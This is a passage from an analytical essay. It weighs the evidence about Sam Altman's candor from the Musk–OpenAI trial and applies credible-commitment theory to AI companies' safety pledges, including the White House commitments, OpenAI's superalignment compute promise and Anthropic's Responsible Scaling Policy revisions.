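In a blog post in April 2026, soon after the New Yorker article, Altman wrote that he wasn't proud of being averse to conflict, which he said had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. He also wrote that he wasn't proud of how he had handled his conflict with the old board. This fits Murati's complaint fairly well. Someone who hates arguments may agree with whoever is in the room, and so tell different colleagues opposite things. He may not intend to deceive anyone, but he is still hard to rely on.

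OpenAI's staff also supported him. After the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. This shows that they wanted him back, but not that they thought he was honest. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of shares, which his dismissal had put in doubt. Murati and Sutskever, who had made the most detailed complaints about him, also signed the letter.

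Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said at the time that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the trial he testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. He regretted the consequences of the dismissal but did not withdraw what he had written about Altman. In his deposition, he did criticize the board, saying it had rushed because it was inexperienced.

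The strongest testimony for Altman's candor may come from the directors who took over. In May 2024, after dealing with him directly for about six months, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers wrote in The Economist that they had found him highly forthcoming on all relevant issues. But they had decided to keep him, so admitting that he was evasive would have made them look foolish. He also had good reason to be careful with directors so soon after losing his job.

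### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board. The firm concluded that the dismissal was within the board's discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

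OpenAI's summary adds that the old board acted in good faith and that its decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the company's finances or the company's statements to investors. It also criticizes the board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

The finding that Altman's conduct didn't require dismissal is some evidence in his favor, because the investigators would have been less likely to reach it if they had found clear proof of repeated, deliberate lies to the board. But it doesn't show that he was truthful, since a board can reasonably keep a chief executive who has said false things if they were minor or if losing him would do more damage.

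It is hard to say how much weight the WilmerHale review deserves, because OpenAI published only a summary. Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale produced no written report and gave its findings orally to Taylor and Summers. Outsiders therefore can't find out whether the investigators examined the claims about safety approvals one by one, or whom they believed.

A company may have legitimate reasons to avoid a written report, which could expose confidential witnesses or give material to people suing it. But without a report, a chief executive's opponents will naturally suspect that it would have embarrassed him, and OpenAI can't easily show that they are wrong. Toner and McCauley responded to the announcement by saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

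Sutskever's testimony is of little help here. He said that the law firm had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors in Musk's case unanimously found that he had sued too late. They didn't decide whether Altman had lied to anyone. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed Musk's claims, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

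Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. The law gave him three years to sue on the first claim and two on the second, and he sued in 2024. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the jurors found that any harm had occurred before the cutoff dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim.

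Most of the disputes over Altman's candor are about later events. They came up at trial mainly because Musk's lawyer, Molo, wanted jurors to distrust Altman as a witness, so a verdict for Musk wouldn't have established that Altman had deceived Toner or Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but a finding that Musk sued too late doesn't establish that.

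Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. If the appeal goes ahead, the judges will first have to consider whether he sued in time. His appeal is sometimes confused with another that had reached the same court by the summer, which concerns xAI's accusation that OpenAI stole trade secrets about data centers.

### How independent the witnesses are

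Many people have called Altman dishonest. DW reports that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who said Altman wasn't trustworthy. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that McCauley's recorded testimony included the phrase "toxic culture of lying". Altman told the court that he disagreed with the witnesses against him.

Nearly all of these witnesses had fallen out with Altman, lost a position or joined a competitor, but most also have something that supports their credibility.

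| | Reason for doubt | Reason for trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Toner and McCauley** | Lost their board seats when Altman returned | Held no shares in OpenAI or in a competitor it might help them to promote |
| **Sutskever** | Founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence | Still had a stake in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his legal fees |
| **Murati** | Founded a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab | Wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 |
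| **Zilis** | Works for a Musk company and has four children with him | Was a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| **Amodei** | Leads Anthropic | Compiled his memos while he worked at OpenAI |

Amodei's memos matter because he left OpenAI long before Murati gave Sutskever her screenshots, so they are a separate source of complaints. But he wasn't neutral either. Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman should have rejected these demands outright.

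Sutskever also said that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic in the days after it dismissed Altman. He recalled that Toner was the director who most supported the merger, but he didn't know which side had proposed it. Because the talks came after the dismissal, they aren't evidence of why Toner voted to dismiss Altman, though they might make a listener wonder how she saw the two companies.

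A larger problem is that the witnesses relied on one another. Suppose a director thinks there is a 50% chance that Altman is unusually unreliable, and that a colleague is three times as likely to call him dishonest if he is than if he isn't. If Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had each independently concluded that he was dishonest, their complaints would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, and the director should be about 99% sure that he is unusually unreliable. If the other three had only been repeating Murati, the ratio would be 3 and the director should be 75% sure.

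The four accounts were only partly independent. Sutskever took much of his memo from Murati, and the directors had read it when they voted. But Sutskever had dealt with Altman directly for years, and Toner says she discovered the problem with the GPT-4 approvals on her own. If the four accounts are worth about two independent ones, the ratio is 9 and the probability is 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, but counting accusers exaggerates the evidence because it treats each account as independent.

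The evidence also came from people who were looking for faults. Sutskever's memo didn't list the times Altman had told the truth, and a determined critic could probably fill some pages about any chief executive who speaks to hundreds of people a month. Musk's lawyers then chose the most damaging testimony for the jury. But OpenAI's lawyers could question the same witnesses, and they got Sutskever to admit how much of his memo was secondhand.

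### What the record supports

People often draw three conclusions from this dispute without separating them: that Altman made particular false statements, that he is generally unreliable, and that he is insincere about the dangers of AI. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before it. Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, drew all three. He was one of 12 former OpenAI employees who supported Musk's case in a 2025 court filing. He wrote in a declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. This led Markov to suspect other lies, and to believe that OpenAI had only ever treated its charter and mission as "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not directly address the allegations about Altman and said its mission would remain the same.

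The first conclusion is probably true of at least one statement. Murati gave a sworn, firsthand account of the safety review, and she complained before she left OpenAI. Toner's account of the GPT-4 approvals is weaker evidence, because she gave it outside court and the paperwork isn't public. The claims about ChatGPT's release and the startup fund are mainly about what Altman left out. It is still unclear whether he misquoted McCauley or knew about the equity clause.

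The two safety claims make the second conclusion more plausible because both favored a faster release. In each, Altman reportedly overstated the clearance a product had or understated the clearance it needed. If he were careless, each mistake would be about as likely to favor a slower release, and both would favor a faster one only about a quarter of the time. If he tended to hear or say what suited him, both almost always would, which makes the pair of mistakes about four times as likely as it would be under carelessness.

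This probably overstates the case, because colleagues are much more likely to notice and remember when a chief executive wrongly says that a model doesn't need a review than when the executive wrongly says that it does. The second mistake leads to an unnecessary review, and nobody records it. Even so, a director who knew of both episodes should ask for the paperwork whenever Altman says that a safety body has approved something. The director doesn't need to decide whether Altman lies, listens selectively or hates giving people bad news, because the precaution makes sense in each case.

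The complaints about Altman's candor don't justify assuming that everything he says is false. Most of them concern internal matters on which he was under pressure from colleagues who disagreed with one another. An investor can infer little from them about whether he reports OpenAI's revenue accurately, since accountants can check those figures and the law treats misreporting them more seriously.

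The third conclusion has the least support. None of these episodes involves Altman privately saying AI is safe while publicly warning that it isn't. Someone can sincerely fear AI and still mislead his board, perhaps because he thinks his leadership is the best protection against the danger.

But Altman's record does make his warnings less informative. In the earlier example, a regulator who thought 40% of non-believers would issue a general warning became 69% sure that the speaker believed it. If the testimony persuades the regulator that Altman tells people what they want to hear, he might raise that 40% to 80%, and the warning would leave him only 53% sure. The warning alone would then be weak evidence of Altman's sincerity, though still not evidence against it.

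## What makes a commitment credible

A promise from an AI executive deserves trust if she will still have good reason to keep it when she most wants to break it. She may be sincere when she makes the promise and still break it later. A promise is more reliable when outsiders can detect a breach and impose a penalty larger than what she gains from it, and when that penalty grows with the temptation.

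### Why sincere promises fail

Suppose a chief executive promises in January that her company won't release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for 30 days. In October a competitor launches a better product, and she would lose several large customers if she waited 30 days. She releases her model after a week of tests.

She didn't lie in January. Economists call her problem *time inconsistency*, which means that someone prefers one choice in advance and another when she has to carry it out. A regulator who was certain in January that she was sincere, but who saw a 30% chance of a rival launch that would make her give way, should have been only 70% sure that she would keep her word.

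A leader can make a promise more believable by giving up some of her freedom to break it. The economist Thomas Schelling described this as a paradox, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Patell and Guest (2026) quote him in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how countries could reassure one another about AI. The same idea applies to an AI company that wants its competitors to slow down. They have little reason to trust its promise to do the same if it can speed up again whenever it likes.

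### A test for self-interested leaders

Let *g* be what a leader gains by breaking a promise, *p* the chance that others detect the breach, and *R* the penalty she suffers if they do. The penalty includes any fine, lost customers, dismissal and the loss of future trust. If she cares only about her own interests and weighs gains and losses equally, she keeps the promise when

> *g* < *p* × *R*

| Gain (*g*) | Chance of detection (*p*) | Penalty (*R*) | Expected penalty (*p* × *R*) | What she does |
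|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Breaks the promise |
| 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | Keeps it |
| 50 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | Breaks it |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 20 | Breaks it |
| 50 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | Keeps it |

If the gain from breaking the promise rises to 50 while the penalty stays at 20, the leader will break it even if she is certain to be caught, so better monitoring won't help. A promise that a company makes while its models earn little therefore needs a penalty that rises with the gain from breaking it. If the penalty is always twice the gain, for example, she will keep the promise whenever detection is more likely than not, however large the gain is.

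The credibility of a commitment depends on what the leader herself would gain by breaking it, the penalty she would face, and how likely she thinks she is to be caught. If the company pays the fine while she collects a bonus for the early release, even a very large fine may hardly affect her decision. A regulator with an excellent but secret way of catching breaches won't deter her until she hears about it.

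A leader who thinks breaking promises is wrong may keep a promise even if it fails this test, but a regulator who can't tell whether a leader thinks this way should still want the promise to pass.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments have long had trouble convincing one another that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can try. They can *tie their hands* by ensuring that they will suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by angering voters at home. Or they can *sink costs* by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) credits Fearon with separating commitment from signaling, which scholars had often confused.

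Tying hands raises *R* in the test, but a *sunk cost* doesn't affect the comparison, because the leader has paid it whether or not she keeps the promise. Suppose the executive spends 15 on a testing laboratory before making her promise, and faces the numbers in the first row of the table. If she keeps the promise, she is down 15. If she breaks it, she gains 10 and expects to lose 6 in penalties, which leaves her down 11, so she breaks it, as she would have without the laboratory.

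An executive's spending can reveal whether she plans to keep her promises. Suppose that being trusted is worth 20 to an executive who plans to keep her promises for years, and 10 to one who expects people to catch her cheating soon. Only the first would pay 15 for a laboratory to win that trust. But the laboratory would be evidence only of her plans at the time, which she could later change.

Tying hands can fail because the audience may not punish a leader who breaks a commitment. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment in which the prospect of audience costs made a government's assurances more credible. An executive who makes a public pledge relies on the same mechanism, with customers, employees and journalists in place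 of voters.

Many acts both use up resources and change what the actor will later want to do. Mobilizing troops costs money whatever happens next, but it also makes a country more likely to win a war, which changes what its leaders will want to do. Slantchev (2005) showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that bluffing becomes possible again when one act has both effects.

### Four kinds of costly signal

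Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. These differences allow four combinations. Fearon left out *installment costs*, which the sender bears over time whatever it does later, and *reducible costs*, which the sender bears at once but can recover by following through.

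In 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The paper set off Altman's quarrel with Toner.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | AI examples from the paper | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | Later, and only after breaking the promise | Public commitments to test models, votes in international bodies | Raises *R* |
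| **Sunk costs** | At once, whatever happens | Licensing and registration requirements, facilities for testing | None |
| **Installment costs** | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips in data centers | None |
| **Reducible costs** | At once, but keeping the promise recovers some of it | More interpretable models, work on standards for AI investment | Lowers *g* or raises the loss from a breach |

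The last column describes pure cases, but most of the examples are mixed. Ongoing verification, for instance, costs money and also makes a breach easier to detect. The higher *p* probably matters more to a regulator than the evidence of good intentions that comes from paying for verification.

The executive's laboratory could also involve a reducible cost. Once she has built it, testing each new model costs her less, so she saves less by skipping the tests. If this cuts her gain from breaking the promise from 10 to 5, an expected penalty of 6 is enough to make her keep it. She could instead raise the penalty by leaving money with a third party who returns it only if she keeps her word. If she would lose an extra 20 when caught, her expected penalty would double to 12, and she would keep the promise even if her gain were still 10.

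Quek points out that a sender may be able to stop paying installment costs. If an AI company promises to fund outside testing for five years, for example, the promise is time-inconsistent, because the company may later prefer not to pay. It may need to tie its hands to make anyone believe the promise.

Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read that a country had threatened war over territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then judged how likely the country was to carry it out. Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only at the highest level, while reducible costs did so even at 2.

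That result suggests that a modest recoverable deposit could add some credibility where a modest public pledge adds none. However, the participants were judging a threat between two imaginary countries, and a regulator who has dealt with a company for years has much more evidence to consider. The experiment also measured what participants believed the sender would do, which may differ from what the sender would actually do.

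### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

*Decoding Intentions* compares two attempts by AI companies to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI published a *system card*, a document describing a model's risks and the tests run on it, when it released GPT-4. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought Anthropic's delay made its commitment to safety more credible because the company accepted the loss of future revenue, which they classed as an installment cost. They thought the system card was a less successful signal. They also criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that its launch may have triggered, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

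Amodei still describes the delay as a sacrifice. In February 2026 he said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, and that holding it back to avoid an arms race was "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). His claim has some support beyond his word, since Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* recounts.

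But the size of the loss is a poor measure of what Anthropic was willing to give up, because few people in 2022 expected ChatGPT to become the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The delay is evidence of Anthropic's priorities only to the extent that its leaders expected it to be expensive when they chose it. CSET gives a related warning that signals can be "inadvertently costly".

The delay may also have failed to prevent a race. Unnamed people told Daily Sabah's source that in November 2022, rumors of Anthropic's project spurred Altman to order a chatbot as quickly as possible. OpenAI had been considering a launch in March 2023. If these people are right, Altman reacted to what Anthropic could do, and its private decision to wait didn't reassure him. A public, binding promise to wait might have worked better, although it would have confirmed that Claude existed.

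Neither the system card nor the delay limited what either company could do with its next model. In April 2026 Anthropic made a similar choice, publishing a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* describes how selected technology partners got access instead. By then Anthropic knew how much a leading model could earn, so this decision is better evidence of what it was willing to lose than the 2022 delay. But Anthropic had not promised to keep withholding the model and could have released it the next week.

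### When power outgrows the penalty

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider an extreme form of the problem, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that anyone can be sure AI could give a country that power. But fear of it might lead an adversary to attack first, so the United States has its own reasons to reassure its adversaries.

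They identify two obstacles and call the first *power shift*. An advantage large enough to tempt the United States to break its commitment would also protect it from punishment. In the test, *g* rises while *R* falls. Other countries would be less able to retaliate, and a sum of money that seems enormous today might be trivial after AI had transformed the economy. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival country, particularly if the United States gained from it.

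The other obstacle is *type shift*, a change in what the promisor wants. New people may take office, or power may change the people who already hold it. Companies face both power shift and type shift. Power shift resembles the end-game problem that decisive AI would create for a leader's reputation, and type shift can occur when a new chief executive feels no obligation to keep her predecessor's promises.

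Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are especially weak here because a government that plans to dominate others has the most to gain from appearing harmless. The same is true of the dishonest executive who valued trust at 10 and wouldn't pay 15 for a laboratory. If that trust would let her gain 50 by breaking a promise at the right moment, she would pay the 15.

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could put assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. But the deposit would have to be larger than the gain from domination, and that may be more than any country could set aside.

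A more drastic option, called a *foreclosure guarantee*, is to make the forbidden act impossible. For example, the government could try to ensure that American AI systems either couldn't or wouldn't help attack another country's independence. If this worked, the temptation to break the commitment wouldn't matter. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Other countries would also have to check that the systems they knew about had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Even a system that passed might help design a successor without the limits, or contribute to research with military uses.

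Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the other side is uncertain. Suppose a rival country would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of losing its independence. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone the power to take that independence away and, if AI can, a 60% chance that the United States would get this power first. The United States then only has to persuade the rival that the chance of American misuse is below a third, because 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3 is 10%. If the rival were certain that the United States would get this power, the chance of misuse would have to be below 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why several imperfect measures together could be enough to prevent a war.

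Regular diplomacy might help with type shift, because each new assurance comes from the people currently in charge. But private assurances are mostly cheap talk, so Patell and Guest see diplomacy mainly as a way to negotiate and monitor stronger commitments.

### What to ask about a promise

The test suggests asking whether a pledge is specific, whether it has a date, and whether outsiders could observe a breach, since these determine the chance of detection. It also matters who may waive the pledge, because a leader who can excuse herself faces no penalty. The last questions are whom a breach would harm and whether they could do anything about it. If the people with a reason to punish the leader can't, *R* may be close to zero.

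Here is an invented pledge of a familiar kind:

> We will test our most advanced models thoroughly and release them responsibly.

A more exact one might read:

> From 1 March 2027, we will not sell a new model until Northgate Laboratory has tested it for 30 days and published its findings. Only our independent directors may waive this rule, and they must first publish their reasons. If we break it, business customers may reclaim everything they pay for the model in its first year.

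| Question | Vague pledge | Exact pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Is it specific?** | No. People will disagree about "thoroughly" and "responsibly". | Yes. It names the laboratory and the length of the test. |
| **Does it have a date?** | No | Yes, 1 March 2027 |
| **Could outsiders observe a breach?** | Only an obvious one | Yes, mostly by comparing the laboratory's report with the date of sale |
| **Who may waive it?** | In effect the chief executive, who decides what it means | The independent directors, in public |
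| **Whom would a breach harm?** | Customers, and anyone the model injures | The same people |
| **Could they act?** | They could complain | Business customers could reclaim their money, but the public could only complain |

The penalty in the exact pledge also grows with the stakes. By skipping the test, the company gains about a month of sales but risks refunding a year of them. If the model becomes ten times as popular, both amounts rise tenfold. But launching a month early could also bring gains that the refund wouldn't offset, such as customers who stay for a decade or a higher share price just before the chief executive sells.

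A credible pledge can still be weak. The exact pledge allows the company to sell a model that Northgate finds dangerous, as long as it waits 30 days and the findings are public. The company could also use an untested model internally or give it away. The vague pledge arguably covers all of these cases, and a conscientious leader might do more to honor it than the exact one requires. A regulator who can't tell whether the leader is conscientious would do better to ask for an exact pledge with fewer gaps.

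A pledge in a contract gives customers a clearer legal claim than a pledge on a website, but members of the public whom the model might harm usually have no contract.

### When the facts change

An exact promise can force a bad decision. Suppose that, ten days into Northgate's test, criminals begin exploiting a flaw in hospital software that the new model is unusually good at repairing. To keep its promise, the company would have to wait another 20 days, leaving hospitals exposed. The rule can also be too lax. Northgate might discover that some dangers take 60 days to find and still insist that it has done everything it promised.

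A promise is more credible if the leader settles the rules for revising it when she makes it, before anyone knows whom a change would favor. If she leaves it flexible, she can find a reason for an exception whenever she wants one. The company could let Northgate approve early release to hospitals alone if Northgate agreed that waiting was more dangerous. For other changes that loosen the rule, the company could require 90 days' public notice and exclude any model already under test, while letting the leader make the rule stricter at once. The executive who faced a rival launch in October would then gain little by loosening the rule, because the change would come too late to help her.

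These rules depend on whoever applies them. Directors who would lose money may sincerely see a competitor's launch as an emergency, and a laboratory that relies on the company for income may be reluctant to refuse the company's requests. A clause that allows changes "when circumstances require" would restore the freedom the executive claimed to have given up.

Rules can also be too permanent. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for fixing an AI system's principles indefinitely could also preserve badly chosen or malicious ones. A company can avoid being stuck with a bad promise by giving it an expiry date, after which the directors must renew or replace it. Regulators should check whether that date falls shortly before the company expects to finish its most powerful model, because the promise would then no longer apply when the company was most tempted to break it.

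## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that required little effort, but have done worse on those that would slow them down or use up resources they want for new products. Outsiders cannot check many other promises, because the companies did not agree to publish proof that they had kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight public promises about safety. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July, and the other eight in September. Apple joined in July 2024. The promises had no legal force, and the administration created no way to monitor them.

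In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect insiders who might steal its models. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

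The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely from one promise to another.

| What the companies promised | Average score | A reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark AI-generated sound and images** | 92% | Companies that make no such models passed automatically |
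| **Publish what models can and can't do** | 64% | Every company described its model's capabilities |
| **Study risks to society** | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
| **Share information about risks** | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with the government |
| **Attack their own models to find weaknesses** | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
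| **Use AI on society's greatest problems** | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| **Reward outsiders who report flaws** | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| **Protect model weights from theft** | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies' average score for protecting them is very low, though the exact figure is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give Palantir, a data company, zero in one place and full marks in another.

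A company can score low without having broken its word. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no published evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that documented keeping 16 of the 30 parts of its promises would score 53%, whether or not it kept the other 14. Secrecy is also easier to justify for some promises than others. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief, but a company that offers rewards for reporting flaws has good reason to advertise the rewards.

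The scores can also be too generous. When a commitment was vaguely worded, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also acted against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. And every AI company wants customers to know what its model can do, so publishing this does not show that a company would keep a promise it disliked.

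The July 2023 signatories also limited their promises to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that never built such a model could have ignored most of the commitments without breaking them. Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model whether or not the commitments covered it, so their scores are more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether a company kept its promises.

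The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes a broader scorecard. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no other company did better than a D. The two scorecards put the same companies near the top. However, the institute grades how safe a company's practices are, so a company can get a poor grade without having promised anything better.

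### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

Individual promises are more informative than an average, especially when a company had a reason to break them. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to try to solve *superalignment*, the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

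Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) then reported that the team had received far less computing power than promised, citing half a dozen unnamed people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI reassessed the team's computing budget every quarter. Quartz summarized reports that OpenAI's leaders had also repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

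Leike criticized OpenAI under his own name. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, but he was describing his own team's work, and his account fits what the unnamed sources said.

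One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The words "secured to date" also matter a great deal at a company that is growing fast. If a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles its supply every year, it has a total of 1,500 over four years. Twenty percent of the first year's supply is 20 units, while 20% of the four-year total is 300.

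| What "20%" could mean | Units over four years | Share of the company's total |
|---|---|---|
| **20% of everything the company has each year** | 300 | 20% |
| **20% of the first year's supply, every year** | 80 | 5.3% |
| **5% of the first year's supply, every year** | 20 | 1.3% |

Someone who heard "20%" in 2023 probably imagined the first row, but the wording supports the second or third.

In a letter to senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI said it had always meant to dedicate the 20% to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still keeping the commitment. Altman said the same publicly. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI introduced the team and dedicated the 20% to "this effort" in a single sentence. Outsiders can't check the broader claim without knowing how much computing power OpenAI's other safety work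 used and what the company counted as safety work.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of The New Yorker's investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power. If that is right, the team got less in its first year than even the least generous row of the table would have given it, which is 5%. OpenAI could have planned to catch up later, but it disbanded the team instead.

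OpenAI probably broke the pledge if it was a promise to the superalignment team, but if it was a promise to safety work in general, it is impossible to verify. The shortage alone is weak evidence of dishonesty, because OpenAI may have meant the pledge in July 2023 and then found that its products needed more chips than it expected. OpenAI's later explanation to the senators is more troubling, because the company could have said that it had promised too much but instead described the promise in a way that made the team's complaint irrelevant.

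### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), was more exact. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and listed the precautions each level required. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models for which it could not yet take the required precautions.

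Anthropic backed this up by promising to test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, to have a designated employee report to the board every quarter, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it has adequate safeguards in place.

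Anthropic kept part of this promise. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for a new model. It had no proof that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The company later called the cost of these safeguards "reasonable", so activating them is only modest evidence of what it would sacrifice to keep its commitments.

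Anthropic dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it listed measures the whole industry should take to keep the risk of catastrophe low, but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It replaced much of the old policy with regular reports on the risks of its models and public goals, which it described as "not hard commitments".

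Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post the same day:

1. Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either.
2. Governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety.
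3. The strictest precautions might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had judged that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

Anthropic justified giving itself more flexibility by arguing that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

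The argument may be right. If a pause by one company wouldn't make the world safer, a leader who cares about safety has a reason not to pause. But Anthropic had foreseen the problem in 2023, when it warned of a "race to the bottom" in a footnote to its first policy and wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. Under version 3.0, it can cite the risks from competitors' models as part of its case for going ahead, but only with the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

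The 2023 policy also described when Anthropic might substantially loosen the rules. Its example was an emergency in which a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic promised to consult governments first. Ordinary competition among American companies is far less serious than that. But Anthropic had always said it would update the policy, and the first version stated that the board could change it.

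Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued for version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made those commitments. His role is an example of how a change in personnel can weaken old promises.

Anthropic has kept part of its commitment to pause. It still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up research if it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. This promise applies only while Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures. The race is close, and Anthropic decides whether either condition applies, so it will seldom have to pause against its will. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's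 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic revised this pledge openly. It announced the change, published its reasons and left the old versions available for comparison. It also changed the policy before reaching the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep. That timing helps its case for honesty, because it didn't wait until it was in breach. But it also meant that Anthropic received credit for the promise for more than two years and then avoided the most demanding part of keeping it.

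In an essay on its website, OpenAI makes a looser promise of the same kind, to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Because this promise sets no threshold, OpenAI would hardly ever have to revise it. The company can decide that no pause is needed, and nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

### Google's weapons pledge

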